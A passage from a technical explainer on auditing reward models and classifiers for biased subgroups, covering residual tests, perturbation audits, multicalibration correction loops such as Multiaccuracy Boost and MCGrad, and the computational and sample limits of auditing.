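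Power is the chance that a test detects a bias that exists. In simulations with ten features, the new test had more power than every alternative that Feng and colleagues tried, and in some settings twice the power of a test that bins outputs by predicted residual. But the miscalibrated subgroups in these simulations made up 30% to 80% of the population, so the results provide little evidence about rare subgroups. The simulations also showed that the auditor should be a different kind of model from the one it audits. Kernel logistic regression was better at finding the errors of a random forest than another random forest was, which did poorly because the audited model had already learned most of what trees can learn from the data.

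They then audited two models trained on real data, a random forest that predicts hospital readmissions and a neural network that flags toxic comments. The toxicity model is more like a reward model, because it scores text from an embedding. With audit sets of between 2,000 and 8,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.05, the new test again had the most power. It found that the readmission model overestimated risk and the toxicity model underestimated toxicity. An earlier version of the paper, *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023), audited a model of one-year mortality at a tolerance of 0.025. In that audit, the new test's rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods.

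A plot of the running total also helps show how widespread the miscalibration is. For readmissions, the total rose briefly and then fell, which suggests a small subgroup. For toxic comments, it climbed steadily, which suggests widespread miscalibration. Feng and colleagues then shuffled one feature at a time and recorded how far the test statistic dropped. The most important feature in both audits was the model's own prediction. The second was the patient's number of contacts with the hospital in the readmissions audit, and whether the comment related to Black identities in the toxic comments audit. These plots are only a guide, because the test shows that some miscalibrated subgroup exists but doesn't confirm any particular description of it.

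### Testing with altered inputs

Residual audits use up fresh labels. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids collecting more by reusing labelled pairs from a benchmark. It alters the prompt or the answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, then tests whether the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer falls.

Let M be the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model gives to the preferred answer before the change, and M′ the probability afterwards. If the preferred answer comes first, its label is 1 and the two residuals are M − 1 and M′ − 1. Subtracting them cancels the label, so M − M′ measures how far the change moved the residual, provided that people's preferences stay the same. Any bias that was already there and didn't change also cancels, so a reward model that overrates flattery equally before and after the change will pass.

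Zang and colleagues use a paired permutation test, whose statistic is the average of M − M′ divided by its standard error. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so they flip the signs at random B times and count the number of times, c, that the statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). They also report an effect size, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. This depends on how consistent the differences are as much as on how large they are, so an average drop of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04 gives the same effect size, 0.5, as an average drop of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4.

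Zang and colleagues test each reward model in ten scenarios. Five alter the prompt by adding emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. Five alter the answers by swapping in synonyms, expanding them, adding Markdown structure, translating them, or combining translation with expansion and structure. Running ten tests per model produces some false positives, which they limit with a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The standard procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. To keep this rate below q across L tests, the procedure finds the largest k such that at least k of the p-values are no greater than q · k/L, and reports the tests with those p-values as findings. With ten tests, q = 5% and four findings, the threshold is 0.02. The variant divides each threshold by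 the estimated probability that the scenario has no effect. If that probability is one half, the threshold rises to 0.04, so the test becomes more sensitive where real effects seem common.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Vulnerabilities were more common in chat and safety than in mathematics and code. They write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both prompt and answer changes in chat, but their results table shows significant drops on both for only 15, and on at least one for 22. Translation caused a significant drop in 22 models and synonyms in 20, compared with 13 for an irrelevant web link and four for expanded answers. It isn't clear how much of this is bias. Swapping key words for synonyms can make an answer worse, and Zang and colleagues describe synonyms and translation as altering the answer's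 "semantic core". If people's preferences also weaken, the reward model's confidence should fall. New human labels on a sample of altered pairs would settle the question.

To test whether the audit predicts training outcomes, they used PPO to train two policies against each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. One policy trained on clean data, and the other on altered prompts with instructions that steered its answers towards the altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, under instructions to ignore style. The higher a reward model's risk in the audit, the less often the policy trained on altered prompts won, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

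That correlation is inflated because the models were chosen from the two ends of the scale. If all five low-risk models had beaten all five high-risk ones, with the order within each group random, the correlation would still average about −0.76. The training data also came from the same benchmark as the audit and used the same kinds of alterations. The experiment suggests that a reward model sensitive to certain alterations gives worse guidance when the training data contains them. It did not test whether a policy would exploit the weaknesses found by the audit on its own.

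### Whether people can interpret what an audit finds

After a residual audit on an embedding, someone still has to work out what the overrated outputs have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this with slice discovery algorithms, which cluster inputs in an embedding to find groups where a model often fails. The model detected objects in photos. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 photos and wrote down what kind of photo they thought the model struggled with. Some groups came from one of two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. Johnson and colleagues then gathered photos that fitted each description and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that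 type of object.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The students found both algorithms' groups easier to describe, but a description that fitted most of a group's photos was no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% across all the algorithms' groups. The three students who saw each group also often disagreed, giving equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups and three different ones for 30%.

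Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause the problem by selecting for errors. A cluster of failures on snowy photos can look coherent even if the model handles most such photos well. The top-scoring outputs of a residual audit can mislead readers in the same way. Even if the top 20 are all apologetic answers to medical questions, the reward model may not overrate such answers in general.

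Some later evaluations don't show whether people draw correct conclusions about a model from the groups they see. In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), which finds such groups in image data, all four participants preferred it to its predecessor on every criterion, but preference doesn't show that their conclusions were right. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores its groups by how closely they match error groups known in advance, so no human reader is involved.

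A developer can avoid the trap by treating a description as a hypothesis and testing it separately. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) does this with a tool that tries to find every example that fits a description, whether or not the model fails on it. *GH-ESD* (2025), which works on images, also starts from hypotheses and accepts one only if errors become more common as examples fit it more closely. For a reward model, the developer would gather apologetic medical answers without looking at their scores, have people label them, and compute the average residual. If the average is clearly positive, the description can join the fixed list of groups for the next audit.

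## Correcting the reward model step by step

If an audit finds a function h(x) that tends to be high where the reward model's scores are too high, subtracting a small multiple of h from the scores removes some of the bias. The remaining bias may follow a different pattern, so the developer audits the corrected scores and repeats the process until they pass.

### The loop and why it ends

Each round has four steps:

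1. Fit h to the residuals f(x) − y, keeping its values between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] on labels that played no part in fitting h. If the result is at most α, stop.
3. Replace every score f(x) with f(x) − η · h(x), where η is the step size.
4. Raise any score below 0 to 0, and lower any score above 1 to 1.

The corrected model is the original reward model followed by a list of adjustments, so the developer needs the reward model's scores but not its weights.

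The loop has to end because every correction lowers the mean squared error, E[(f(x) − y)²], by a fixed minimum. Expanding the square gives

old error − new error = 2η · E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] − η² · E[h(x)²]

The first expectation is greater than α, since otherwise the loop would have stopped. The second is at most 1, because h lies between −1 and 1. With η = α, the error therefore falls by at least 2α² − α² = α². Clipping the scores can only reduce the error further, because the labels also lie between 0 and 1. If the squared error starts at no more than 1, it can fall by α² at most 1/α² times before reaching zero.

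At α = 0.05 the limit is 400 rounds, but most audits should end much sooner. Much of the squared error usually comes from randomness in the labels, which no correction can remove. The loop can remove only the mean squared bias, which is the average squared gap between the score and the true chance of a pass. If the mean squared bias starts at 0.03, the loop can make at most 12 corrections that each reduce it by 0.0025.

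For an ordinary subgroup, the best step is to subtract the group's whole average residual b from every member's score. If the group makes up a fraction γ of the outputs, this lowers the squared error by γb². Hébert-Johnson and colleagues analyse this version with every score starting at 1/2. If every group makes up at least γ of the outputs and the loop corrects any group with a bias above α, it needs on the order of 1/(α²γ) corrections.

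### Overlapping groups

When groups overlap, correcting one changes the bias of the others. Suppose the audit distribution has equal shares of long code, long prose, short code and short prose, and the auditor checks two groups, "long" and "code". Each row of the table shows the average residuals after a correction.

| | Long code | Long prose | Short code | Short prose | All long | All code | Mean squared bias |
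|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.03 |
| Lower "long" by 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| Lower "code" by 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Raise "long" by 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.025 | 0.00375 |

Correcting the bias on code makes the reward model underrate long answers, which it had previously scored without bias, and correcting that makes it slightly overrate code again. The mean squared bias still falls with every correction, and each correction introduces less new bias than the one before.

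Both groups start out overrated by 0.2. Correcting both at once would subtract 0.4 from long code, which belongs to both groups, and leave all four cells underrated by 0.1. The mean squared bias would be 0.01, twice what remains after making the first two corrections in sequence.

Repeating the loop forever would bring the averages for long answers and code to zero, but the mean squared bias would settle at about 0.0033. Short prose belongs to neither group, so the loop never corrects it and it stays underrated by 0.1. Adding "short" and "prose" to the subgroup class would let the loop remove the bias completely.

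### Reusing labels

The proof assumes that each audit measures a real correlation, which becomes harder to guarantee as the loop goes on. The second function depends on the first correction, and therefore on the labels used to make it. If every round uses the same labels, the loop gradually fits their noise. Kim and colleagues assume a fresh sample for each round, but 2,000 labels split over ten rounds leave only 200 each. When labels are scarce, they suggest pooling them and adding random noise to the estimates, which limits how closely the corrections can follow individual labels.

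Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same idea, borrowed from differential privacy, to prove that a multicalibrated predictor will generalise to new data. Their guarantee requires a number of labels proportional to log|C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5), where |C| is the number of subgroups. With α and γ both at 0.1, that is ten million times log|C|, before any constant factor, so the guarantee is little help in planning a real audit. A developer can instead set aside some labels that the loop never uses and run a final audit on them.

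### Multiaccuracy Boost

Multiaccuracy Boost, the algorithm Kim and colleagues propose, changes the loop in two ways. It first splits the inputs at an initial score of 1/2, because a model may wrongly accept outputs for different reasons than it wrongly rejects them. In each round, the auditor fits one function on all the inputs, one on those initially scored above 1/2 and one on the rest. The algorithm keeps the function most correlated with the residual, and stops if that correlation is at most α.

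The other change is that the correction multiplies the odds instead of subtracting from the score:

f(x) / (1 − f(x)) becomes exp(−η · h(x)) · f(x) / (1 − f(x))

The update applies only to the part of the data on which the auditor fitted h. With ηh = 0.5, a score of 0.5 falls to 0.38 and a score of 0.9 falls to 0.85. Scores always stay between 0 and 1, so they don't need clipping.

This form suits reward models trained on comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that the first answer wins are the difference between the two rewards, so the update subtracts ηh from that difference. If h is itself a difference g(first answer) − g(second answer), the correction replaces the reward r with r − ηg, which can score single answers. A linear regression on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, with no constant term, always gives such an h.

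Other functions of a pair may not translate into a corrected reward. Suppose h is +1 when the first answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. For answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, g would have to rise by 1 from 100 to 200 words, by 1 from 200 to 300, and by only 1 from 100 to 300. No function can do that, because the first two rises add up to 2. The correction would therefore repair the predicted preferences but would not give a score to train on.

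The convergence proof tracks cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. An update lowers it by at least

η · E[h(x) · (f(x) − y)] − η²

Kim and colleagues allow for an error of α/4 in estimating the correlation. With η = α/4, each update still lowers the cross-entropy by at least α²/16. If the initial cross-entropy is ℓ, the algorithm therefore stops within 16ℓ/α² rounds. The number of labels needed is roughly the number of rounds times d/α², where d measures the complexity of the subgroup class and is at most log|C| when the class is finite.

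They also prove a "do no harm" bound on classification error, the share of inputs that fall on the wrong side of 1/2. Take a subgroup S with a share of at least γ that the auditor checks in both directions, and choose β so that α ≤ βγ. Then

error on S after correction ≤ 3 × (error on S before) + 4β

The split at 1/2 limits how many correct predictions the corrections can reverse. If the original model was nearly always right about the members of S that it scored above 1/2, nearly all of them have the label 1. Each member with label 1 that the corrections push below 1/2 adds at least 1/2 to the total underrating on that part of S. The final audit limits this total, so the corrections can have pushed only a few such members below 1/2.

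The bound is loose. For a subgroup with a 10% share and an initial error of 2%, a tolerance of α = 0.001 gives β = 0.01 and allows the error to rise to 10%. Checking such a small tolerance would take on the order of a million labels. The bound also doesn't cover how the corrections reorder outputs on the same side of 1/2. A policy learns from the differences between those outputs, so the bound offers a reward-model developer less than its name implies.

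### Correcting a face classifier

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a neural network that labels faces as male or female. They trained the network on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photos, and it was 98.4% accurate on CelebA's test photos. They modeled the experiment on Gender Shades, a study that found commercial systems of this kind far less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

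They corrected the classifier separately with two sets of audit photos. LFW+a has a demographic mix similar to CelebA's, and its test set has 6,880 photos. PPB, the set built for Gender Shades, is balanced by sex and skin tone but has only 855 photos for auditing and 415 for testing. The auditor was a ridge regression on an embedding from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. It received no information about race or sex beyond the label.

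The regression fit the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score, 1/(1 − f(x) − y), instead of the plain residual. This gradient is larger in magnitude for confident mistakes. For an input with label 0, it is 2.5 at a score of 0.6 and 10 at a score of 0.9. Beyond 10, the target was smoothed to limit outliers. If the auditor can learn this gradient well enough, the number of rounds grows with log(1/α) instead of 1/α². The loop ended after seven rounds on LFW+a and five on PPB.

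The table gives error rates in percent. The retrained version is the same network after Kim and colleagues retrained its last two layers on the audit photos.

| | LFW+a before | LFW+a corrected | LFW+a retrained | PPB before | PPB corrected | PPB retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
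| Black or dark-skinned women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Black or dark-skinned men | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Other women | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other men | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The overall error rate of 4.1% for the corrected classifier on LFW+a is probably a mistake. Women make up 21% of the test photos and men 79%, and weighting their error rates by these shares gives about 4.9%. The error rates by race give the same result. If so, the true overall gain on LFW+a is about half a percentage point.

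Errors on women fell by half or more on both datasets, and errors on dark-skinned women in PPB fell by more than two thirds. But errors on men rose more than fourfold. On LFW+a, there were about 170 fewer mistakes on women and 135 more on men. Kim and colleagues write that correction doesn't significantly affect groups that were already classified well, but these results seem inconsistent with that claim. The tradeoff was much better on PPB, with about 28 fewer mistakes on women and three more on men.

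The earlier comparison of representations comes from this experiment. On PPB, the autoencoder's embedding had an overall error of 3.9%, against 4.3% for the classifier's last layer and 5.1% for its second-to-last layer. On LFW+a, the embedding was best for women, with an error of 11.3% against 13.6% for the last layer and 12.6% for the second-to-last. It was worst for men, at 3.2% against 2.6% and 2.4%. If the embedding's overall error on LFW+a was really 4.9%, the second-to-last layer did better, at 4.5%.

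The auditing rounds described earlier, which picked out first women and then dark-skinned women, used PPB. In the first round, the photos with auditor values near zero were all of men in suits, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to treat a suit as strong evidence of a man. Correcting the broad error on women exposed a more specific one on dark-skinned women, although the evidence is only a handful of photos from each round.

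Their two other experiments drew the audit data from the same distribution as the training data. One corrected a neural network that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, using 3,017 more people from the same census data and a depth-five regression tree as the auditor. Over 50 rounds, the error fell from 19.3% to 14.7%. The other used 40,000 real patient records with invented disease labels that followed a different rule in each of four age and sex groups. The error fell from 18.9% to 16.0% overall, and from 36.8% to 26.5% among older women, the group with the least data. No group got worse in this experiment. The audit sets were only about a ninth the size of the original training sets, so gains this large suggest that the initial networks could have been better trained. Kim and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the improvement.

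### Why not retrain?

Anyone with labelled audit data could instead use it to retrain the model. Retraining had lower overall error than correction on both face datasets, and no group in PPB did better with correction. Correction did better only for black people in LFW+a, and its advantage among black women was about five photos out of 145.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller audit sets. Correction improved relative to retraining as the audit set shrank, and it could outperform retraining when labels were especially scarce, both overall and in the groups with the most initial bias. This is expected, because a ridge regression has far fewer parameters to estimate than two layers of a network.

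A developer who owns the reward model and has plenty of labels should therefore try retraining first. Correction makes more sense when the developer has only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, or uses an LLM judge that is available only through another company's interface. A developer can also do both, because the audit works on a retrained model. Retraining alone doesn't show whether a pattern remains in the errors, but the correction loop runs until its auditor can no longer find one.

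### Correcting each level of the score

The basic loop can miss errors that cancel between high and low scores. In the earlier example, some long answers scored 0.8 but should have scored 0.6, while others scored 0.3 but should have scored 0.5. Multiaccuracy Boost would catch these errors because it checks scores above and below 1/2 separately, but it can still miss errors that cancel on the same side of 1/2.

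The original multicalibration algorithm, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, searches combinations of a subgroup and a narrow band of scores. When it finds a combination with a bias above α, it shifts those scores by the average error. The long answers scored 0.8 would move to 0.6, and those scored 0.3 would move to 0.5. Each shift moves outputs into new bands, where they may introduce bias in a group that was calibrated before, so the algorithm has to keep checking.

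Smaller groups also slow progress. If the bands are about α wide, the algorithm may have to correct a combination of group and band that holds only α²γ of the outputs. Fixing a bias of α there lowers the squared error by just α⁴γ, so the limit on the number of corrections rises from the order of 1/(α²γ) to 1/(α⁴γ), a hundredfold increase when α is 0.1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, in return, the corrected predictor's squared error is at most 6α above the original's, and any large change to the predictions makes them more accurate.

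*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with ordinary regression. Its algorithm rounds all scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1. For each grid value, it fits a regression that predicts labels from features, using only the outputs with that score. The predictions, rounded to the grid, become the new scores, and the process repeats until the squared error stops falling.

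This works because finding a multicalibration failure is nearly equivalent to finding a better regression. If a function h correlates with the residual by at least α among outputs that score v, then a scaled and shifted copy of h predicts their labels with squared error at least α²/E[h²] lower than v does, by the same algebra as in the basic loop. Conversely, if the scores are calibrated overall and some h has squared error lower than v's by α at that level, then h correlates with the residual there by at least α/2. A developer can therefore audit each score level with any regression package by checking whether the regression predicts the labels better than a constant.

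Globus-Harris and colleagues also work out when the loop finds the best possible predictor. The regression needs to beat the best constant on every part of the data where the true quality varies. In the earlier four-cell example, a linear regression on length and content type does not meet this condition if all four cells have the same score, so the loop stops without removing the bias. The number of groups matters less than their relevance, since even a constant predictor is approximately multicalibrated on very many randomly chosen groups.

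### MCGrad

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Meta uses in production. The developer supplies features but no list of groups. MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by the previous ones.

In each round, the trees receive the features and the current prediction f(x), and learn an adjustment h to the log-odds F(x). Because they can split on the prediction as well as the features, a single branch can pick out "long answers that score above 0.8". The new log-odds are

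θ · (F(x) + h(x, f(x)))

where θ is a single number, usually close to 1, chosen to minimise the loss. Boosting deliberately takes small steps, and θ makes up for this without the need for many more trees. The adjustment changes the predictions, which can create new errors at the new score levels, so the next round starts again with the new predictions as a feature.

MCGrad has two protections against overfitting. First, it sets some data aside and stops as soon as another round would raise the loss on that data, so it may make no correction. It then refits on all the data with the chosen number of rounds. Second, it requires f(x) · (1 − f(x)) to add up to at least 20 within each leaf of a tree. A hundred outputs with scores near 0.5 total about 25, which meets the requirement, but a hundred outputs that score 0.99 total only about 1. Without this rule, a tree could isolate a few extreme scores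 that happened to share a label and push them to 0 or 1.

Tax and colleagues prove that the training loss never rises between rounds, and that the multicalibration error shrinks as the predictions converge. They don't give a convergence rate in terms of the number of rounds. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) claims the first such rates for this kind of algorithm.

They tested MCGrad on 11 tabular datasets by using it to correct logistic regression models. They measured the largest calibration error in any subgroup relative to its sampling noise, as in the measure M described earlier, for both a large, automatically generated set of groups and a list of fewer than 15.

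| | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees given the listed groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad on average matched or beat the two rival multicalibration methods, even though they were given the listed groups in advance and it wasn't. It had the lowest error on ten of the 11 datasets for the generated groups, but on only five for the listed ones. MCGrad ran for 20 to 35 rounds on four of the large datasets, and stopping after one round more than doubled the error on six of the 11. Part of the gain in accuracy surely comes from adding boosted trees to a logistic regression, which would improve most such models whatever their calibration.

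The production results are better evidence on that point. On one of Meta's platforms, the 27 live models were already boosted trees with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a model's scores. MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of them in live comparisons, and Meta switched those models to MCGrad. On a second platform, MCGrad lowered the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models in one period and 80.3% of 65 models in another. The median reductions were small, at 1.39% and 0.86%.

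Some models got worse despite the early stopping. In the second period, the worst tenth lost at least 4.85% in precision-recall performance, which measures how well a model separates positive cases from negative ones. Tax and colleagues checked a sample of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as drawing the training and test sets from different populations. They warn that MCGrad can do harm when the data shift after the correction. Their paper covers only yes-or-no labels and doesn't test MCGrad on text, though later work has applied it to LLM judges.

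### When correction adds little

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and measured the calibration error of the group where it was highest, using a smoothed version of the binned error. They tested the original multicalibration algorithm and a newer family of algorithms against simple recalibration and no correction.

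On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were mostly well calibrated on the listed groups too. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, correction lowered the worst group's error by no more than 0.01 on three datasets and made no significant difference on a fourth. On a fifth dataset, of mortgage applications, these models started out worse calibrated, and correction lowered the error by 0.03 to 0.07. Support vector machines, single decision trees and naive Bayes, which tend to be badly calibrated, almost always improved by 0.05 or more.

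Correction also uses labels that could have trained the original model. The auditor needs separate examples because a flexible model fits its training data closely, so little bias shows up there. On the mortgage data, the split between training and correction that gave the worst group the best calibration lowered a neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points. Results also depended heavily on the settings. Many settings did not improve on the uncorrected model, and the best ones varied with the dataset and the model.

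Language and image models improved more. The original algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. That error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision model that detects tumours in tissue images, from 0.09 to 0.05 for a network that classifies Amazon reviews, and from 0.06 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a small language model trained to flag toxic comments. These text classifiers resemble reward models more closely than the tabular predictors do. However, Hansen and colleagues chose the groups by hand, so the results don't show whether an auditor could have found them.

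The two papers agree where their data are most alike, although Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues. MCGrad reduced the worst-group error by only 2.8% and 4% on the medical-visits and credit-default datasets, which each have at most 30,000 examples. Its largest gains came on census datasets with over half a million examples, and with many more groups than Hansen and colleagues checked. The algorithm can correct smaller errors when it has more data, and there are more errors for it to find when it checks more groups.

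Hansen and colleagues recommend trying simple recalibration before multicalibration, because isotonic regression has no settings to tune and often does nearly as well. For DistilBERT, it did better than either multicalibration method, lowering the worst group's error to 0.032. This advice doesn't apply to a reward model used for optimisation. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answer afterwards, apart from ties. The correction has to depend on length to rank a better short answer above an overrated long one.

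## Why large and overlapping families of subgroups are hard to search

A correction removes only the bias that an auditor has found. With a list of twenty subgroups, the auditor can find the bias by averaging the residuals in each one. A developer who doesn't know what the reward model overrates needs to search a far larger class of subgroups. That search can take too long to run, rare groups contain too few labels, and repeated audits on the same labels begin to find spurious patterns. Faster computers help only with the first of these problems. The results below come from learning theory and research on fair prediction, not from tests on reward models.

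### Counting the groups

Suppose 50 yes-or-no attributes describe each output, such as whether it contains code, an apology or a citation. A group might be defined by four of them, as in "code, a citation, no apology, no table". There are 230,300 ways to choose the four attributes and 16 ways to set their values, which makes 3,684,800 groups. With a few thousand labels, an ordinary computer can check them all in minutes. But using six attributes per group gives about a billion groups, and using ten gives about ten trillion. With 500 attributes to choose from, using just four per group gives 41 billion.

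The running time of the original multicalibration algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore asked when an algorithm can find a biased group without checking every group.

### Auditing and agnostic learning

They answer that auditing a class is about as hard as a well-known problem called weak agnostic learning. Agnostic learning means finding a function that predicts the labels about as well as the best one in a class C, without assuming that any function in C predicts them well. A (ρ, τ)-weak agnostic learner has to succeed only when some c in C has a correlation E[c(x) · z] above ρ with the labels z. It must then return a function h, not necessarily in C, whose correlation with z is above τ, where τ is no larger than ρ.

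Such a learner can serve as an auditor if the developer gives it the residuals as labels. Whenever some function in C correlates with the residuals by more than ρ, the learner returns a function h that also correlates with the residuals, and subtracting a small multiple of h lowers the squared error. For multicalibration, the developer runs the learner separately on each band of scores, setting the residuals outside the band to zero. The learner must be very sensitive because the proof requires ρ to be at most α²λγ/2, where α is the tolerance, λ the width of a band and γ the share of the smallest group. If all three are 0.1, the learner must detect a correlation of 0.00005.

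The reduction also works in the other direction. For any inputs whose labels y are half 1 and half 0, a predictor that gives every input 0.5 has residuals of 0.5 − y, so each residual determines its label. If a group's average residual is −0.3, for example, 80% of its labels are 1. An auditor that always found the biased groups in C could therefore learn any labels that C can predict.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar equivalence for a different audit, which checks whether a classifier accepts members of some group at an unusual rate. The violation is the group's share of the population times the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. When the classifier accepts half of all applicants, a group with violation v gives a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions with accuracy of at least 1/2 + v. For example, if the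 classifier accepts 90% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population, the violation is 0.08, and guessing "accept" inside the group and "reject" outside it is right 66% of the time. Conversely, a rule with accuracy 1/2 + v yields a group with a violation of at least v/2.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that training a multicalibrated predictor in some other way does not avoid the search. Given labels between −1 and 1, any method that produces a multicalibrated predictor for C also produces a weak agnostic learner, which outputs the sign of each prediction. If the labels in some large group lean positive, the predictions there have to lean positive too. Because the predictions are calibrated, their signs are right more often than wrong. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) extends the link to predictors with more than two outcomes and shows that auditing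 and agnostic learning reduce efficiently to each other in that setting.

Agnostic learning is hard even for simple classes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Kearns and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can audit the following classes on every distribution:

- conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes, such as "code and a citation and no apology"
- linear threshold functions, which include an input if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a cut-off
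- polynomial threshold functions of bounded degree.

Ridge regression on an embedding avoids this difficulty by solving an easier problem. It finds the weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates that best fits the residual, rather than the most biased group that can be defined by a cut-off on such a sum.

These results don't rule out auditing in practice. Searching conjunctions is hard when they can be of any length. With a limit of four conditions, the time to check every group grows with the fourth power of the number of attributes, which is slow but polynomial. The hardness results also concern the worst distribution, while the equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each distribution separately. So if an ordinary learning algorithm can predict the residuals on the developer's own data, it can audit that data. Kearns and colleagues relied on this when they used simple regressions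 to audit classifiers on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. They trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across groups, although the regressions may have missed some differences.

### How a greedy search fails

Suppose each of the 50 attributes holds for half of the outputs, independently of the others, and four of them affect the reward model's errors. The model overrates an output by 0.2 if an even number of the four hold and underrates it by 0.2 if an odd number do. This pattern is called a parity, and the earlier example with long and short code and prose was a parity of two attributes. Any group that fixes three or fewer of the four attributes contains equal numbers of overrated and underrated outputs, so its average residual is zero.

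A greedy tree takes the best single split at each step, and here none of the first three splits reduces the error except by luck. The gap of 0.4 appears only when a branch that has already split on three of the four relevant attributes splits on the last one. If noise determines the first three splits, the chance that all three use relevant attributes is 4 in 19,600, or 1 in 4,900.

More labels would not help the tree much, and 1,000 are already enough for the audit to identify the correct parity function. With that many labels, the correct function has a correlation of about 0.2 with the residual, while the highest correlation that any wrong parity of four attributes reaches by chance is only about 0.08. If ten attributes mattered instead of four, that chance maximum would rise to about 0.11, so 1,000 labels would still be enough. But the number of candidates would rise from 230,300 to about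 ten billion, and computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method exists for learning parities from noisy labels.

Real biases are probably easier to find. Suppose the reward model overrates outputs by 0.3 only when all four attributes hold, which is the case for one output in sixteen. For each of the four attributes, outputs that have it are then overrated by 0.0375 on average, and outputs that lack it are scored correctly. With 10,000 labels, that gap is nearly four standard errors, so a greedy tree will usually split first on one of the four. With 1,000 labels, the gap is only about one standard error, and some of the 46 irrelevant attributes will often show larger gaps by chance.

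### Measuring the error of a finished model

Checking whether an existing predictor is multicalibrated can be harder than training a multicalibrated one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) considers auditors that search C only through empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a routine that returns the function in C that best fits a set of weighted examples. Even when this routine is fast, estimating a predictor's multicalibration error can be NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect an efficient method to exist. Yet an efficient algorithm can use the same routine to train a multicalibrated predictor from scratch.

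The search is hard because the usual error adds up a single group's absolute bias at each score level. The group may be overrated at some levels and underrated at others, so the auditor has to find the group and the pattern of signs together. With m score levels there are 2^m patterns, and Okoroafor's exact method runs the routine once for each. Ten levels require 1,024 runs, which is manageable, but a hundred levels require more than 10³⁰.

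A stricter condition, swap multicalibration, is easier to check. It lets the auditor choose a different group at each score level, so the auditor can search each level separately and 2m runs are enough. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if the swap error is low, the ordinary error is too. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly avoid a joint search by bounding the bias in each band separately. A customer checking another company's reward model would do well to use one of these versions or a small number of bands.

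### Labels and rare groups

When a yes-or-no label is close to a coin toss, the noise in one residual has a standard deviation of about 0.5. To detect an average bias of 0.1 at four standard errors, the developer needs a standard error of 0.025, which requires (0.5/0.025)² = 400 labels in the group. If the group makes up 1% of the outputs and the developer labels outputs at random, they need 40,000 labels overall. For a group that makes up 0.1%, they need 400,000.

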